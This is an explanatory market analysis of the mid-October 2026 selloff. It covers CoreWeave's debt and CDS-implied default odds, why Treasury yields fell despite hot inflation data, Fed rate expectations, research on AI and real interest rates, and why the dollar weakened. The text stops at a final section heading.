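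Markets first reacted as they usually do to an inflation shock. By 9:15 a.m. in New York, before the stock market opened, the 2-year Treasury yield was up 15 basis points at 4.94% and the 5-year yield was at its highest since 2007. The dollar index had risen 0.57% to 102.75, an 18-month high, according to 每日经济新闻's *美元指数触及18个月来新高，最新上涨0.57%* (2026). The chance of an October Fed rate rise implied by futures prices briefly passed 50%, up from about 19% the day before.

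The 10-year yield jumped as well, then fell back to finish nearly flat, at about 5.20%. The dollar kept more of its gain and ended at 102.554, up 0.37% (东方财富网's *美元指数14日上涨*, 2026). The S&P 500 had its worst day since July. The Dow slipped only 0.1%, but the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, lost 1.9%, as much as the Nasdaq. 凤凰网's *本月第二次，AI领域上演“砸塌美债收益率”式大跌* (2026) links the reversal in Treasuries to alarm about CoreWeave, whose shares fell more than 15% that day, their third-largest one-day drop since the company went public.

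### What happened to CoreWeave's debt

CoreWeave had issued about $22 billion of bonds and taken out about $26 billion of loans. Its ability to repay them depends on whether the AI laboratories that rent its computing power can keep paying for years.

In July the company had sold bonds maturing in 2031 with a coupon, or fixed annual interest payment, of 9.75%. By mid-October their yield had reached about 16%, which, with about five years left to maturity, implies a price of roughly 79 cents on the dollar.

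Another CoreWeave bond, due in 2032, yielded more than 15%, and its credit spread passed 1,000 basis points. A Treasury of similar maturity yielded about 5%, so around two-thirds of the bond's yield was compensation for the risk of lending to CoreWeave. Spreads that wide usually mean lenders see default as a real possibility.

Credit default swaps (CDS) put a number on that possibility. A CDS works like insurance: the buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The cost of five-year protection on CoreWeave rose by 135 basis points on Wednesday, or $135,000 more each year to insure $10 million of debt. Traders turn the premium into a probability with an approximation like this one:

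probability of default within 5 years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × premium ÷ (1 − recovery rate))

The convention is to assume that lenders will recover 40% of their money after a default. On that assumption, a premium of 12% a year implies a default probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, which is the figure 凤凰网 reported for CoreWeave.

That figure depends on how much lenders expected to recover. If they expected only 20%, the same premium would imply a probability of 53%. Sellers of protection also charge extra because defaults tend to happen when their other investments are doing badly, so the implied probability is normally higher than the true chance of default. The 135-basis-point jump is better evidence of how quickly lenders had become worried than of how likely a default was.

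Falling bond prices hurt CoreWeave when it has to replace maturing debt or borrow more to buy chips. They don't raise the interest on its existing fixed-rate debt. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson estimated that the company paid about 9% on its debt and earned only about 1% on its assets. At 9%, interest on $48 billion of debt is $4.3 billion a year. Replacing $10 billion of that debt at 15% would add $600 million a year. Luria compared the company to subprime debt, the risky American mortgages behind the 2008 crisis, and warned that its shares could become worthless if it could not keep refinancing.

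His argument applies to any company that borrows to build data centers, which is how the worry spread. Armina Rosenberg, a portfolio manager at Minotaur Capital, pointed out that some of the laboratories that rent computing power do not yet earn enough to cover its cost. Investors began to ask whether these customers would still have the cash to pay in three or four years. If lenders share this doubt, they will charge all such borrowers more, some projects will become unprofitable, and orders for chips and servers will fall. Dell, which makes servers for AI data centers, was down 7.4% at one point on Wednesday.

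Debt from stronger companies lost value too. 金融界 reported that some of Meta's long-term financing traded well below its issue price and that some Oracle bonds had hit lows. The rise in Treasury yields since the summer may explain part of this, but it can't explain why CDS on some AI companies cost more than ever before. Kenneth Goh of UOB Kay Hian, a Singapore broker, thought the strain could spread next to private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). He argued that stricter lending alone could slow construction, even without a wave of defaults.

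Doubts about financing had affected South Korean trading before CoreWeave's shares slumped. SK Hynix, which makes memory for AI servers and so depends on the same orders, fell more than 4% on 8 October, after the news about OpenAI, and more than 4% again on 12 October, after Hock Tan's warning. With the CoreWeave episode, credit prices came to reflect these doubts too.

### 15 October: the Treasury rally

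Treasuries were already rallying before Thursday's economic data came out. By early morning in New York, the 10-year yield had fallen 8.4 basis points to 5.105%, a three-week low.

The producer price report, which measures what businesses charge for their output, then showed the largest monthly rise in four and a half years. Prices rose for both goods and services, so the increases were no longer confined to energy. Retail sales also grew more than economists had expected, partly because gasoline cost more. Taken alone, these numbers were a reason to expect higher yields.

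Treasury yields fell further on Thursday. At 11:21 a.m., MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026) reported the 10-year yield down 14 basis points at 5.064%, on course for its biggest one-day drop in more than a year. The 30-year yield was down 13 basis points at 5.394%, heading for its biggest drop since November 2024. Yardeni's 10-year figure for the day is 5.10%, which suggests the yield rose a little later on. Traders now saw a 72% chance that the Fed would leave its rate alone in October, after two Fed officials said it could wait.

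MarketWatch also mentions reports that Anthropic's revenue growth had stalled. They came a week after the news about OpenAI and raised doubts about a second laboratory whose payments are supposed to help cover the cost of new data centers. Companies had ordered chips and buildings on the assumption that demand would keep growing fast, so stalled growth mattered even if revenue did not fall. That week BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, cut its view of American shares to neutral, partly because AI shares had become more volatile, and took a more favorable view of Treasuries, especially short-term ones.

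Shares fell on Thursday morning as investors fled from AI shares into bonds, which is what the day is often remembered for. Shares then recovered. All the main indexes finished higher, and the Dow reached its highest close in a month, according to dpa-AFX's *Dow Jumps To Highest Closing Level In A Month* (2026). The Nasdaq gained 0.08%. The dollar index fell by about half a percent to around 102.0.

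### 16 October: the dollar's weekly fall

Stock markets in Asia and Europe closed higher on Friday, so the fall in New York had not spread worldwide. American chipmakers fell again, with Intel down 5.8% and Micron 5.6%. The Nasdaq lost 2.1% and the S&P 500 1.1%, and both had their worst week since June, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). Over the week the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, while the Dow gained 0.7%. The S&P 500 ended Friday 2.0% below its record of 6 October, and the Nasdaq ended 5.3% below its record of the same day.

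The S&P 500 had been remarkably calm until Wednesday, and Bank of America credited options dealers. Dealers with the positions they held at the time hedge by buying shares when the index falls and selling when it rises, which makes moves smaller in both directions. Michael Ball, a market strategist, warned that this support would shrink sharply if the index fell below 7,700. The index held above that level on Wednesday and Thursday but closed at 7,659 on Friday. Even so, Friday's loss was no larger than Wednesday's. The VIX, which uses S&P 500 option prices to measure how much investors expect the index to move, was slightly above 17 on Thursday, below its long-run average of nearly 20.

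The Iran conflict had become more threatening again by the end of the week. ABC News reported on Friday that the Trump administration was preparing options that included using one of America's largest conventional bombs, barely a week after the president had ruled out an attack before the elections.

The dollar index was down 0.41% at 101.63 early on Friday, New York time (每日经济新闻's *美元指数跌0.41%，报101.63点*, 2026), but recovered about half of that loss by the evening. It ended the week at about 101.84, calculated from the next session's change in 东方财富网's *美元指数19日上涨* (2026). That was roughly 0.4% lower than a week earlier, the first weekly fall in five weeks, but almost exactly where the index had stood on 6 October, when shares were at their records. The dollar had risen during the first days of the selloff and lost that gain in the last two days.

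## Why Treasury yields fell after hot inflation data

The 10-year Treasury yield fell by about 14 basis points between the close on Tuesday 13 October and the close on Friday 16 October 2026, although consumer and producer prices had both risen faster than economists expected.

The inflation surprise was small. 财联社's *CPI强化加息预期？* (2026), a Chinese news agency report, shows that economists correctly predicted the 0.6% monthly rise in consumer prices. Their forecasts were 0.1 percentage points too low for the annual rate and for core prices. If prices end up 0.1% higher than expected and then rise as forecast, the owner of a 10-year bond loses 0.1% of purchasing power in total, or about one basis point a year. A monthly surprise matters to a long bond mainly when it changes investors' expectations for later inflation or Fed policy. This helps explain why yields didn't rise much, but not why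 they fell.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Mike Thompson, who helps run portfolios at Little Harbor Advisors, told MarketWatch that if the selloff led companies to cut capital spending on AI, GDP growth could slow so much that Treasuries would rally even after a hot inflation report. Prashant Newnaha, a rates strategist at TD Securities, took a similar view in 金融界, saying that falling AI shares were forcing investors to lower their growth forecasts, so government bonds were working as a hedge again. Yardeni pointed to an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-center operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return. Projected revenue was $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that. If lenders believed those figures, they would charge more for loans, and companies would build less.

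Damien Boey of Wilson Asset Management offered a related explanation that does not require growth forecasts to change. Lower yields usually lift the shares of fast-growing companies. This time, he said, falling share prices frightened investors into buying bonds, which pushed yields down.

Thierry Wizman of Macquarie told Reuters that lower AI investment would also reduce the supply of bonds. A pension fund with a fixed sum to invest in high-quality bonds can lend to Meta or to the US government. The more Meta borrows, the higher the yield both must offer. By mid-October 2026, companies with investment-grade ratings had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds that year, 29% more than at the same point in 2025, led by the largest technology companies, according to Bloomberg figures cited in EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026).

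The positioning explanation concerns investors who had bet against Treasuries by selling Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds at a set price on a later date. These investors profit if bond prices fall, and they have to buy the futures back to close the bet. If prices rise instead, many of them buy at once, which raises prices further. MarketWatch reported that data from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had recently shown such bets at extreme levels.

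Reuters attributed the fall in yields mostly to the Fed. Several officials had said the Fed could wait before raising its rate again, and traders lowered their odds of a rise at the 27–28 October meeting.

Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Yields that should fall most | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker growth | 2 to 10 years | Yields after inflation fall, and the move lasts |
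| Less AI borrowing | 10 to 30 years | The term premium falls, and other high-quality bonds gain too |
| Buying back of bets | Wherever the bets were largest | A fast move with little connection to news, perhaps partly reversed later |
| A more patient Fed | 2 years and shorter | Yields fall when officials speak, along with the odds of a rise |

### The odds of an October rate rise

The Fed had raised its rate by a quarter point in September, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Traders estimate the odds of the next rise from futures on that rate:

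chance of a quarter-point rise ≈ (rate implied after the meeting − current rate) ÷ 0.25

If futures prices imply a rate 0.10 points higher after the meeting, the chance is 40%. Futures prices also include some compensation for risk, so this figure isn't a pure forecast.

| Time | Implied chance of an October rise |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | about 47% |
| 7 October | about 19% |
| 13 October | about 19% |
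| 14 October, soon after the consumer price report | briefly above 50% |
| 14 October, evening | about 40% |
| 15 October | about 28% |
| 16 October, morning | 13% to 16% |

Most sources report the chance that the Fed would hold its rate, and the table shows the remainder as the chance of a rise because hardly anyone expected a cut. The figure for 7 October comes from a headline linked in 每日经济新闻's *美债收益率多数下跌，10年期美债收益率跌0.19个基点* (2026). On the same day, Ruberry (2026) noted in *US Fed minutes show bank is unlikely to hike rates in October* that traders did expect a rise in December.

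Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on Wednesday 14 October, before the consumer price report came out, that she saw no need to hurry. Traders already knew her view when they pushed the odds above 50%, so it is a poor explanation for the retreat that followed.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said after the report that the Fed would probably have to raise its rate further, but she saw no reason to rush in October. She said traders had reacted strongly at first, then calmed down after studying the details, because gasoline had caused most of the rise in inflation. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed was more worried, since services prices were still rising by more than 5% a year, but he also preferred to wait for more data. In the remarks that 财联社 reports, neither gave AI or the stock market as a reason.

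Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, spoke in Bangkok on Friday and gave no hint of an October rate rise. ActionForex's *Dollar Extends Slide as Fed Warsh Refuses to Revive October Hike Bets* (2026) put the chance of no change at 83.9% that morning, while Reuters put it at 87%. His remarks can't explain Thursday's rally because he made them a day later.

Between Wednesday evening and Friday morning, the chance of a rise fell by about 25 percentage points, which lowered the expected rate by a quarter of a quarter-point, or about 6 basis points. If investors thought the Fed would wait six weeks and raise rates in December instead, that lower rate would apply for only 6 of the next 104 weeks and take less than half a basis point off the 2-year yield. If they thought the rise would never come, the yield should have fallen by the full 6 basis points. It fell by 9 basis points, more than either assumption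 can explain.

Traders expected something closer to a postponement. They still foresaw one rate rise by the end of 2026 and another in 2027, according to Bloomberg's account in EconoTimes. The odds of an October rise therefore explain little of the fall in the 2-year yield and almost none of the fall in the 10-year. Fed remarks could have had a larger effect only by changing the rates investors expected for years to come, but weaker growth would lower those expected rates too. Yields alone can't show whether investors expected a more patient Fed or a weaker economy that would give the Fed less reason to raise rates.

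### What the 2-year, 10-year and 30-year yields did

| Maturity | 13 Oct | 14 Oct | 15 Oct | 16 Oct | Change over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 4.792% | 4.798% | 4.736% | 4.706% | −8.6 basis points |
| 5-year | 5.005% | 4.987% | 4.878% | 4.868% | −13.7 basis points |
| 10-year | 5.213% | 5.188% | 5.062% | 5.075% | −13.8 basis points |
| 30-year | 5.561% | 5.522% | 5.407% | 5.422% | −13.9 basis points |

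These are market quotes from late in the New York day. The government's series, which samples prices in mid-afternoon, shows that the 10-year and 30-year yields both fell less on Thursday, by 9 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury’s 10-Year and 30-Year Yields Fall 9 Basis Points* (2026). The size of Thursday's fall is therefore uncertain by 3 or 4 basis points.

On Wednesday the 2-year yield ended slightly higher and the 30-year yield almost 4 basis points lower, according to closing figures in 每日经济新闻's *美债收益率多数下跌，10年期美债收益率跌2.51个基点* (2026). The inflation news affected short bonds most, since they depend most on the Fed's next decisions, while something else lowered long yields. A more patient Fed would have lowered short yields and raised long ones. Less borrowing and slower growth some years ahead both fit Wednesday's moves well.

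The Fed explanation fits the next few hours better. At 10:06 p.m. in New York, after Daly's interview, the 2-year yield was 8 basis points below its Wednesday close and the 30-year was down 6, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国两年期国债收益率下跌8个基点至4.7235%* (2026). By then it was Thursday morning in Asia and South Korean shares were plunging, with a headline in the same publication reporting an 8% fall. Daly's remarks and the selling of Korean chipmakers reached the bond market within the same few hours, so we can't separate their effects using yields alone.

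By 8:44 a.m. on Thursday, yields had fallen most on long bonds. The 30-year yield was down 14.1 basis points and the 10-year 13.6 (每日经济新闻, *美国长端国债收益率跌幅扩大 20年期和10年期收益率日内跌逾14个基点*, 2026). An hour later, the 2-year was down only 10 (每日经济新闻, *美国2年期国债收益率下跌10个基点，至4.69%*, 2026). Since the late evening, the 30-year yield had fallen another 8 basis points and the 2-year only another 2. Expectations about the October meeting can't explain why long yields fell so much more than short ones.

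The hot producer price report came out at 8:30 a.m., fourteen minutes before the quotes for long bonds. The 10-year yield had already been down 8.4 basis points earlier that morning, and it fell another 5 basis points around the time of news that should have raised it. Some of that further fall may have come before the release. Still, the positioning explanation fits this part of the move best. An investor who has bet against bonds and is waiting for a bad inflation number to push prices down has little reason to keep the bet if the number is bad and prices rise anyway.

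Shares then recovered, but bonds kept their gains. The 10-year yield closed on Thursday at 5.062%, almost exactly its level at 11:21 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *美债收益率集体下跌，10年期美债收益率跌12.60个基点* (2026). If fear alone had sent investors into Treasuries, as in Boey's account, some of the money should have gone back when the fear eased. Only the 2-year yield reversed much of its earlier fall, ending the day down 6.2 basis points.

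On Friday, the Nasdaq fell 2.1%, its worst day of the week, but the 10-year yield rose 1.3 basis points and the 30-year rose 1.5. Those moves are hard to explain if bonds were simply offsetting losses on AI shares. The 2-year yield fell 3 basis points, according to 每日经济新闻's *美债收益率涨跌不一，10年期美债收益率涨1.30个基点* (2026). This pattern fits a more patient Fed, with investors expecting lower rates in the near future but wanting slightly higher yields to hold long bonds, perhaps because they feared more inflation later. Warsh's remarks are the most obvious possible cause.

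A 10-year Treasury had a duration of about 7.8 at these yields, so the changes in yield raised its price by about 0.2% on Wednesday and 1.0% on Thursday, and lowered it by about 0.1% on Friday. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% on Wednesday, rose 0.3% on Thursday and fell 1.1% on Friday. Measured from close to close, Wednesday was the only one of the three days when bonds rose and shares fell.

### How far ahead did expected rates fall?

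The four maturities also show which years the fall in rates applied to. Since a long yield is roughly an average of yearly rates, comparing the 10-year with the 5-year gives the change for years 5 to 10. Weighting each yield by its duration allows for the fact that a bond makes many of its payments early:

change in rates between years a and b ≈ (D_b × change in b-year yield − D_a × change in a-year yield) ÷ (D_b − D_a)

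D_a and D_b are the durations of the two bonds. Duration is about 1.9 for the 2-year, 4.4 for the 5-year, 7.8 for the 10-year and 14.7 for the 30-year. For years 10 to 30, the formula gives (14.7 × 13.9 − 7.8 × 13.8) ÷ 6.9, or a fall of about 14 basis points.

The same calculation gives a fall of almost 18 basis points for years 2 to 5 and about 14 for years 5 to 10, compared with 9 for the first two years. Small errors in the quotes could change these results by a basis point or two.

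A slump in AI capex would do most of its damage over the next few years, so the large fall in years 2 to 5 fits the growth explanation. The small fall in the first two years fits too, if inflation would keep the Fed from cutting quickly. In Gita Gopinath's scenario (section 2), a crash lowered GDP growth by about 2 percentage points. If such a crash led the Fed to hold its rate one point lower for three years, starting two years from now, the 10-year yield would fall by 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 points. A 14-basis-point fall would then mean that investors had raised the chance of such a crash by about 47 percentage points, say from 10% to 57%. That seems far too much for a week in which the S&P 500 lost 1.9%.

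Growth over the next few years is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lower rates in the first five years account for only about 56% of the 10-year bond's price gain, and lower rates after that account for the rest. The 30-year yield also fell partly because of lower rates in the 2040s and 2050s, long after an ordinary recession would be over.

Distant rates often move more than theory suggests. Samuel Hanson and Jeremy Stein found in *Monetary Policy and Long-Term Real Rates* (2015) that when the 2-year yield rose by one percentage point around Fed announcements, the real forward rate ten years ahead rose by 0.42 percentage points. They attributed this to changes in the term premium. By that ratio, a 9-basis-point fall in the 2-year yield would lower distant rates by less than 4 basis points, but they fell by 14. Changes in expected borrowing, investors buying back bonds they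 had bet against, or lower expectations for long-run investment demand could have affected long bonds directly.

### Could less AI borrowing explain the fall in long yields?

Investment-grade companies had sold $1.7 trillion of bonds by mid-October 2026, about $380 billion more than at the 2025 pace. The increase was a little over 1% of US annual output. The Fed's bond purchases of 2010–11 are a rough guide to how removing it would affect yields. The Fed bought $600 billion of Treasuries, then about 4% of output, which lowered the 10-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points by common estimates. Scaled by share of output, removing $380 billion of bonds would lower the yield by about 4 to 8 basis points.

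That would be a sizable part of a 14-basis-point fall, but the estimate is generous because it assumes that the whole increase would disappear, although AI companies had sold only some of it, and that a corporate bond competes with a Treasury as directly as another Treasury does. It also requires the largest technology companies to borrow less. CoreWeave's trouble alone wouldn't reduce the investment-grade total, because its bonds are too risky to be included. News from a week earlier had suggested more borrowing, with Broadcom arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI.

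Mortgage bonds provide a partial check on the supply explanation. If investors expected fewer bonds of every kind, other high-quality bonds should have gained along with Treasuries. An analysis by the housing economist Tom Lawler, published on 21 October (McBride 2026, *Lawler*), showed that the extra yield on mortgage bonds over Treasuries was still close to its highest of the year. Lawler linked the wide gap to larger expected swings in interest rates, which hurt mortgage bonds regardless of supply, so the gap is only mild evidence against the supply explanation.

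A cut in AI capex would both weaken the economy and reduce the supply of bonds, and Wizman didn't present the two as competing explanations. Investors who came to expect such a cut would buy long Treasuries for both reasons at once. The two effects could be separated only if companies kept building without borrowing, or built less but kept borrowing for something else.

### How bets against Treasuries amplified the rally

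Long-term yields had been rising, and bond prices falling, for seven months before the reversal. That attracted commodity trading advisers, funds that use computer models to follow price trends and sell futures when prices have been falling. Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes, reported that these funds started the week with large bets against Treasuries and closed some of them, which added to the rally.

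They hurried because their losses could be large relative to their deposits. A fund that has sold futures on $1 billion of 10-year Treasuries loses about $11 million when the yield falls by 14 basis points. Its deposit may have been only around $20 million, since exchanges typically require about 2% of a contract's face value. Losing about half the deposit in three days forces many funds to add cash or reduce the bet.

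The CFTC's data are weaker evidence than "extreme levels" suggests. Many hedge funds sell Treasury futures while owning the bonds, to profit from the small price difference between them. These funds aren't betting on where yields will go, but their sales add to the total of futures sold. When they close their positions, they buy futures and sell bonds, which has little overall effect on yields. A record number of futures sold can therefore reflect the popularity of this trade, even if few investors expect bond prices to fall.

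The data also arrive late. The CFTC normally publishes Tuesday's positions on Friday, so the latest figures available during Thursday's rally were for 6 October. The first report that could include the buying of 14–16 October would show positions on 20 October, by which time other trades had also changed them. Bloomberg's account of the trend-following funds is more direct evidence, though it gives no dollar amount.

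If the rally had come only from funds closing bets, yields should have risen again when the buying stopped. Instead, the government's series put the 10-year yield at 5.09% on 16 October and, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026), at 4.94% on 30 October. New events lowered yields in the second half of the month, so this decline doesn't rule out a temporary push on 15 October. But positioning can't explain why the rally began, because the funds had no reason to buy until other news had started it. Thompson recognized this and used positioning only to explain the rally's size.

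### Yields after inflation and the term premium

The yields on inflation-indexed Treasuries, known as TIPS, could help to separate the explanations. If investors expected weaker growth, TIPS yields should fall, and expected inflation should fall a little too. If they thought the Fed had become less willing to fight inflation, short-term TIPS yields should fall and expected inflation should rise. If traders were closing bets in Treasury futures, yields on ordinary Treasuries should fall more than TIPS yields, because the futures are on ordinary Treasuries. The gap between the two yields would then narrow, which would look like lower expected inflation. Weaker growth would also narrow the gap, so these two explanations would be harder to tell apart.

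Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared the 10-year Treasury yield with the TIPS yield and found that most of the rise between late February and late September was in the real yield. Lawler found that expected inflation was only slightly higher on 16 October than at the end of 2025. So even with oil above $100 and annual inflation at 3.7%, bond investors had barely changed their view of inflation over the next several years. Lower real yields probably accounted for most of the fall in Treasury yields in October, although this is an inference from the earlier months.

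Lawler also compared three estimates of the term premium, summarized in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the San Francisco Fed developed the models behind them, which use different statistical methods. The Board's model also draws on surveys of forecasters' expectations for short-term rates.

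| Model | Main reason for the rise in the 10-year yield, 31 December 2025 to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ACM (New York Fed) | Nearly all from higher expected short-term rates |
| CR (San Francisco Fed) | Nearly all from higher expected short-term rates |
| KW (Fed Board) | Slightly less than half from a higher term premium |

The 10-year yield rose by about 0.9 points over that period, so the three models' estimates of the term premium's contribution differ by around 0.4 points. That is about three times the 14-basis-point fall of 14–16 October. RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) observed that the term premium eased during the week as investors moved out of technology shares and into bonds. This is consistent with the fall in distant rates, but the estimates vary too much between models to establish how many of the 14 basis points came from the term premium.

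Lawler also noted that investors began to expect higher real rates at about the time AI companies' borrowing needs surged, though he did not claim that one caused the other. If the borrowing did raise rate expectations, part of the rise in yields during 2026 came from the AI build-out, and doubts about the build-out would reverse some of it. Yardeni reached a similar conclusion by looking at growth. He thought yields had risen mainly because the economy was stronger than expected.

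### Research on AI and long-term interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the best-known argument about AI and interest rates before the selloff, in a 2023 essay and then in a working paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They argue that the prospect of either should raise real interest rates today, because people who expect to become much richer or die soon have little reason to save. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

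The standard equation behind this is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If the chance of extinction were 5% a year and growth stayed at 2%, the rate would be 8%.

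Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested whether higher growth expectations raise real rates, using data from many countries. Few governments have issued inflation-protected bonds for long, so the economists estimated real rates by subtracting surveyed inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, contrary to some other recent research. In the 2023 essay, they argued that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years because real yields on long US bonds were low, at below 2%.

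Their theory correctly predicts the direction of October's move. If good news about AI raises real rates, bad news should lower them. Even a small change in investors' beliefs would be enough. Suppose they see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% five years from now. With the same values, and the bond's price averaged over the two outcomes, that chance adds about 0.8 percentage points to a 10-year real yield. Cutting the chance to 8.3% would lower the yield by 14 basis points and would also lower rates far into the future, as happened in October.

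But the news that week was about money, and it doesn't show that the technology was progressing more slowly. Investors learned that OpenAI had earned less than expected, that Anthropic's growth might have stalled and that lenders doubted CoreWeave. Some investors may have concluded that progress was slowing, but a fall of 14 basis points could just as well come from an ordinary cut in investment, even if investors had no opinion about 30% growth. The equation also concerns households' saving, while Thompson and Wizman were talking about companies' spending and borrowing.

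In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how US bond yields moved around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. Yields fell on both the average and the median measure, with the largest moves at long maturities, and yields on Treasuries, TIPS and corporate bonds all stayed lower for weeks. By contrast, the theory of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish implies that long-term yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that transformative AI was closer.

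Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall with a similar model of consumption and saving. In that model, investors must have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, come to see extreme outcomes such as extinction or near-limitless abundance as less likely, or both. Greater uncertainty about growth did not appear to explain the results.

Whether this fits October depends on how investors saw the releases. If they saw them as good news about AI, then good news lowered yields, and the bad news in October should have raised them, but yields fell. If the releases disappointed investors or made extreme outcomes seem less likely, then the releases and the October selloff lowered yields for similar reasons. We can't tell from the average response which reading is right, because it doesn't show what investors had expected before each release.

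Measuring yields over several weeks also captures the effects of other news. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when investors were rushing into Treasuries. Several models were also released in the last two months of 2023, when yields fell steeply, mostly because inflation was slowing and investors expected the Fed to cut rates. With so few releases, one or two such coincidences can change the average substantially.

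The DeepSeek selloff of January 2025, just after the period Andrews and Farboodi studied, suggests a way to reconcile their results with October 2026. DeepSeek's model was good news about what AI could do but bad news for chip sellers, and the 10-year yield fell 9 basis points. In October 2026, AI companies' finances looked worse, there was no comparable technical advance, and yields fell again. In both cases investors had reason to expect less spending on data centers. If yields follow expected AI capex more closely than AI progress, they can fall when a better model makes computing power seem less scarce or when a borrower struggles to pay for chips it has already bought. Two episodes are too few to establish this, and in July 2026, when cheaper models and doubts about capex hit chip shares much harder, the 10-year yield rose over the month.

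## Why the dollar fell instead of attracting safe-haven buying

The dollar index fell 1.1% from its high on Wednesday 14 October to the end of that week. It touched 102.94 after that morning's consumer price report, according to 中财网's *通胀数据推高美元至18月新高 美联储耐心预期回归* (2026). It ended the week at about 101.84. Some accounts of the selloff put the fall at about 1%, which is right only when measured from Wednesday's high, because other starting points give smaller falls.

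| From | To | Change in the dollar index |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 Oct, intraday high (102.94) | Fri 16 Oct, end of day (101.84) | −1.1% |
| Wed 14 Oct, intraday high (102.94) | Thu 15 Oct, Reuters' figure (102.00) | −0.9% |
| Mon 12 Oct, end of day (102.59) | Fri 16 Oct, end of day (101.84) | −0.7% |
| Wed 14 Oct, Reuters' figure | Thu 15 Oct, Reuters' figure (102.00) | −0.44% |
| Fri 9 Oct, Reuters' figure | Fri 16 Oct, morning (101.77) | −0.45% |
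| Fri 9 Oct, end of day (102.22) | Fri 16 Oct, end of day (101.84) | −0.4% |

The dollar index's daily closes during the selloff were all within 1% of each other. The index has an annual volatility of roughly 7%, or about 1% in a typical week (7 ÷ √52), so a weekly fall of 0.4% is unremarkable. It is more surprising that the dollar did not rise in a week when the Nasdaq lost 4.5% and lenders became alarmed about CoreWeave.

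The dollar index finished Wednesday higher, so that day previewed a falling dollar only in the hours after the index peaked. By the afternoon it had fallen back to 102.53, losing a little over half of its gain since Tuesday's close. Shortly after midnight in New York, ActionForex's *AI Credit Fears Eclipse Hot CPI as Treasury Yields Reverse* (2026) already described the dollar as having lost its "haven bid". The dollar fell more sharply later that Thursday, when American shares ended slightly higher.

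### The argument that the dollar is an AI trade

Brent Donnelly, president of the currency research firm Spectra Markets, told Reuters that the dollar was worth selling whenever investors saw a growing chance that AI capital spending had peaked. "The entire US economy is a one-legged stool balanced on the AI trade," he said. Thierry Wizman of Macquarie was more guarded, saying that a cut in AI investment would reduce bond supply and American growth "all else equal". He thought the threat to the dollar could last into 2027.

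Their argument rests partly on interest rates. In September 2025 George Saravelos, head of currency research at Deutsche Bank, wrote that AI machines "appear to be saving the U.S. economy right now" (Fortune, 2025). Noah Buffam, a currency strategist at the Canadian bank CIBC, is cited in 张's *野村：美元最大的新风险* as saying that the AI trade pushed up US rates, which pushed up the dollar. Goldman Sachs began 2026 expecting America's economic lead to shrink and the dollar to weaken. Pound Sterling Live reports that the bank later attributed its change of view to the AI boom and the conflict in the Middle East.

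The argument also depends on foreign purchases of American shares. In the twelve months to August 2026, foreigners bought a net $1,009.6 billion of US shares and a net $464.1 billion of US corporate bonds, according to Treasury figures in EconoTimes' *MUFG Says Dollar Is Vulnerable to an AI Sentiment Reversal* (2026).

Those purchases matter because the United States runs a large current account deficit, meaning it pays other countries more for goods, services and investment income than it receives. 智通财经's *美元从“避险王者”迈向高波动资产?* (2026) puts the 2025 deficit at about $1.12 trillion. Foreigners end up with that many extra dollars each year, and the dollar holds its value only if they want to keep them in American assets. A year's net purchases of shares equal about 90% of the 2025 deficit. If foreigners stopped buying shares, even without selling any, the dollar would probably have to fall until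 other American assets looked cheap enough for them to buy instead.

For years, foreign investors' main US asset was the Treasury bond. Deutsche Bank calculated in September that foreign investors put more than $400 billion into US shares in the second quarter of 2026, far more than in any earlier quarter and well above what they put into debt. Adam Tooze, a historian who writes about finance, likewise observes in *How stable is the profit dollar in an age of “speedball capitalism”?* (2026) that shares increasingly dominate the growth in foreign holdings of US assets.

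Deutsche Bank's Mallika Sachdeva explained in July why the change makes the dollar riskier. Foreign demand for Treasuries tends to rise in recessions and market scares, which used to support the dollar, but demand for shares tends to disappear at those times. Erik Nelson, head of currency strategy at Wells Fargo, compares the money in American technology to the "hot money" that moves in and out of emerging markets. Foreign investment in factories and other businesses, which is much harder to withdraw, has lagged.

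Foreign sales of AI shares don't necessarily weaken the dollar. A Japanese fund that sells Nvidia shares and buys Treasuries, for example, doesn't need to sell any dollars. Treasuries rallied strongly on 15 October, and some of the buyers may have been foreigners leaving AI shares. The dollar weakens if foreign investors take the money home or hedge it, but the fall in share prices alone doesn't show that they did either.

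### What "$1 bought, $10 to sell" measures

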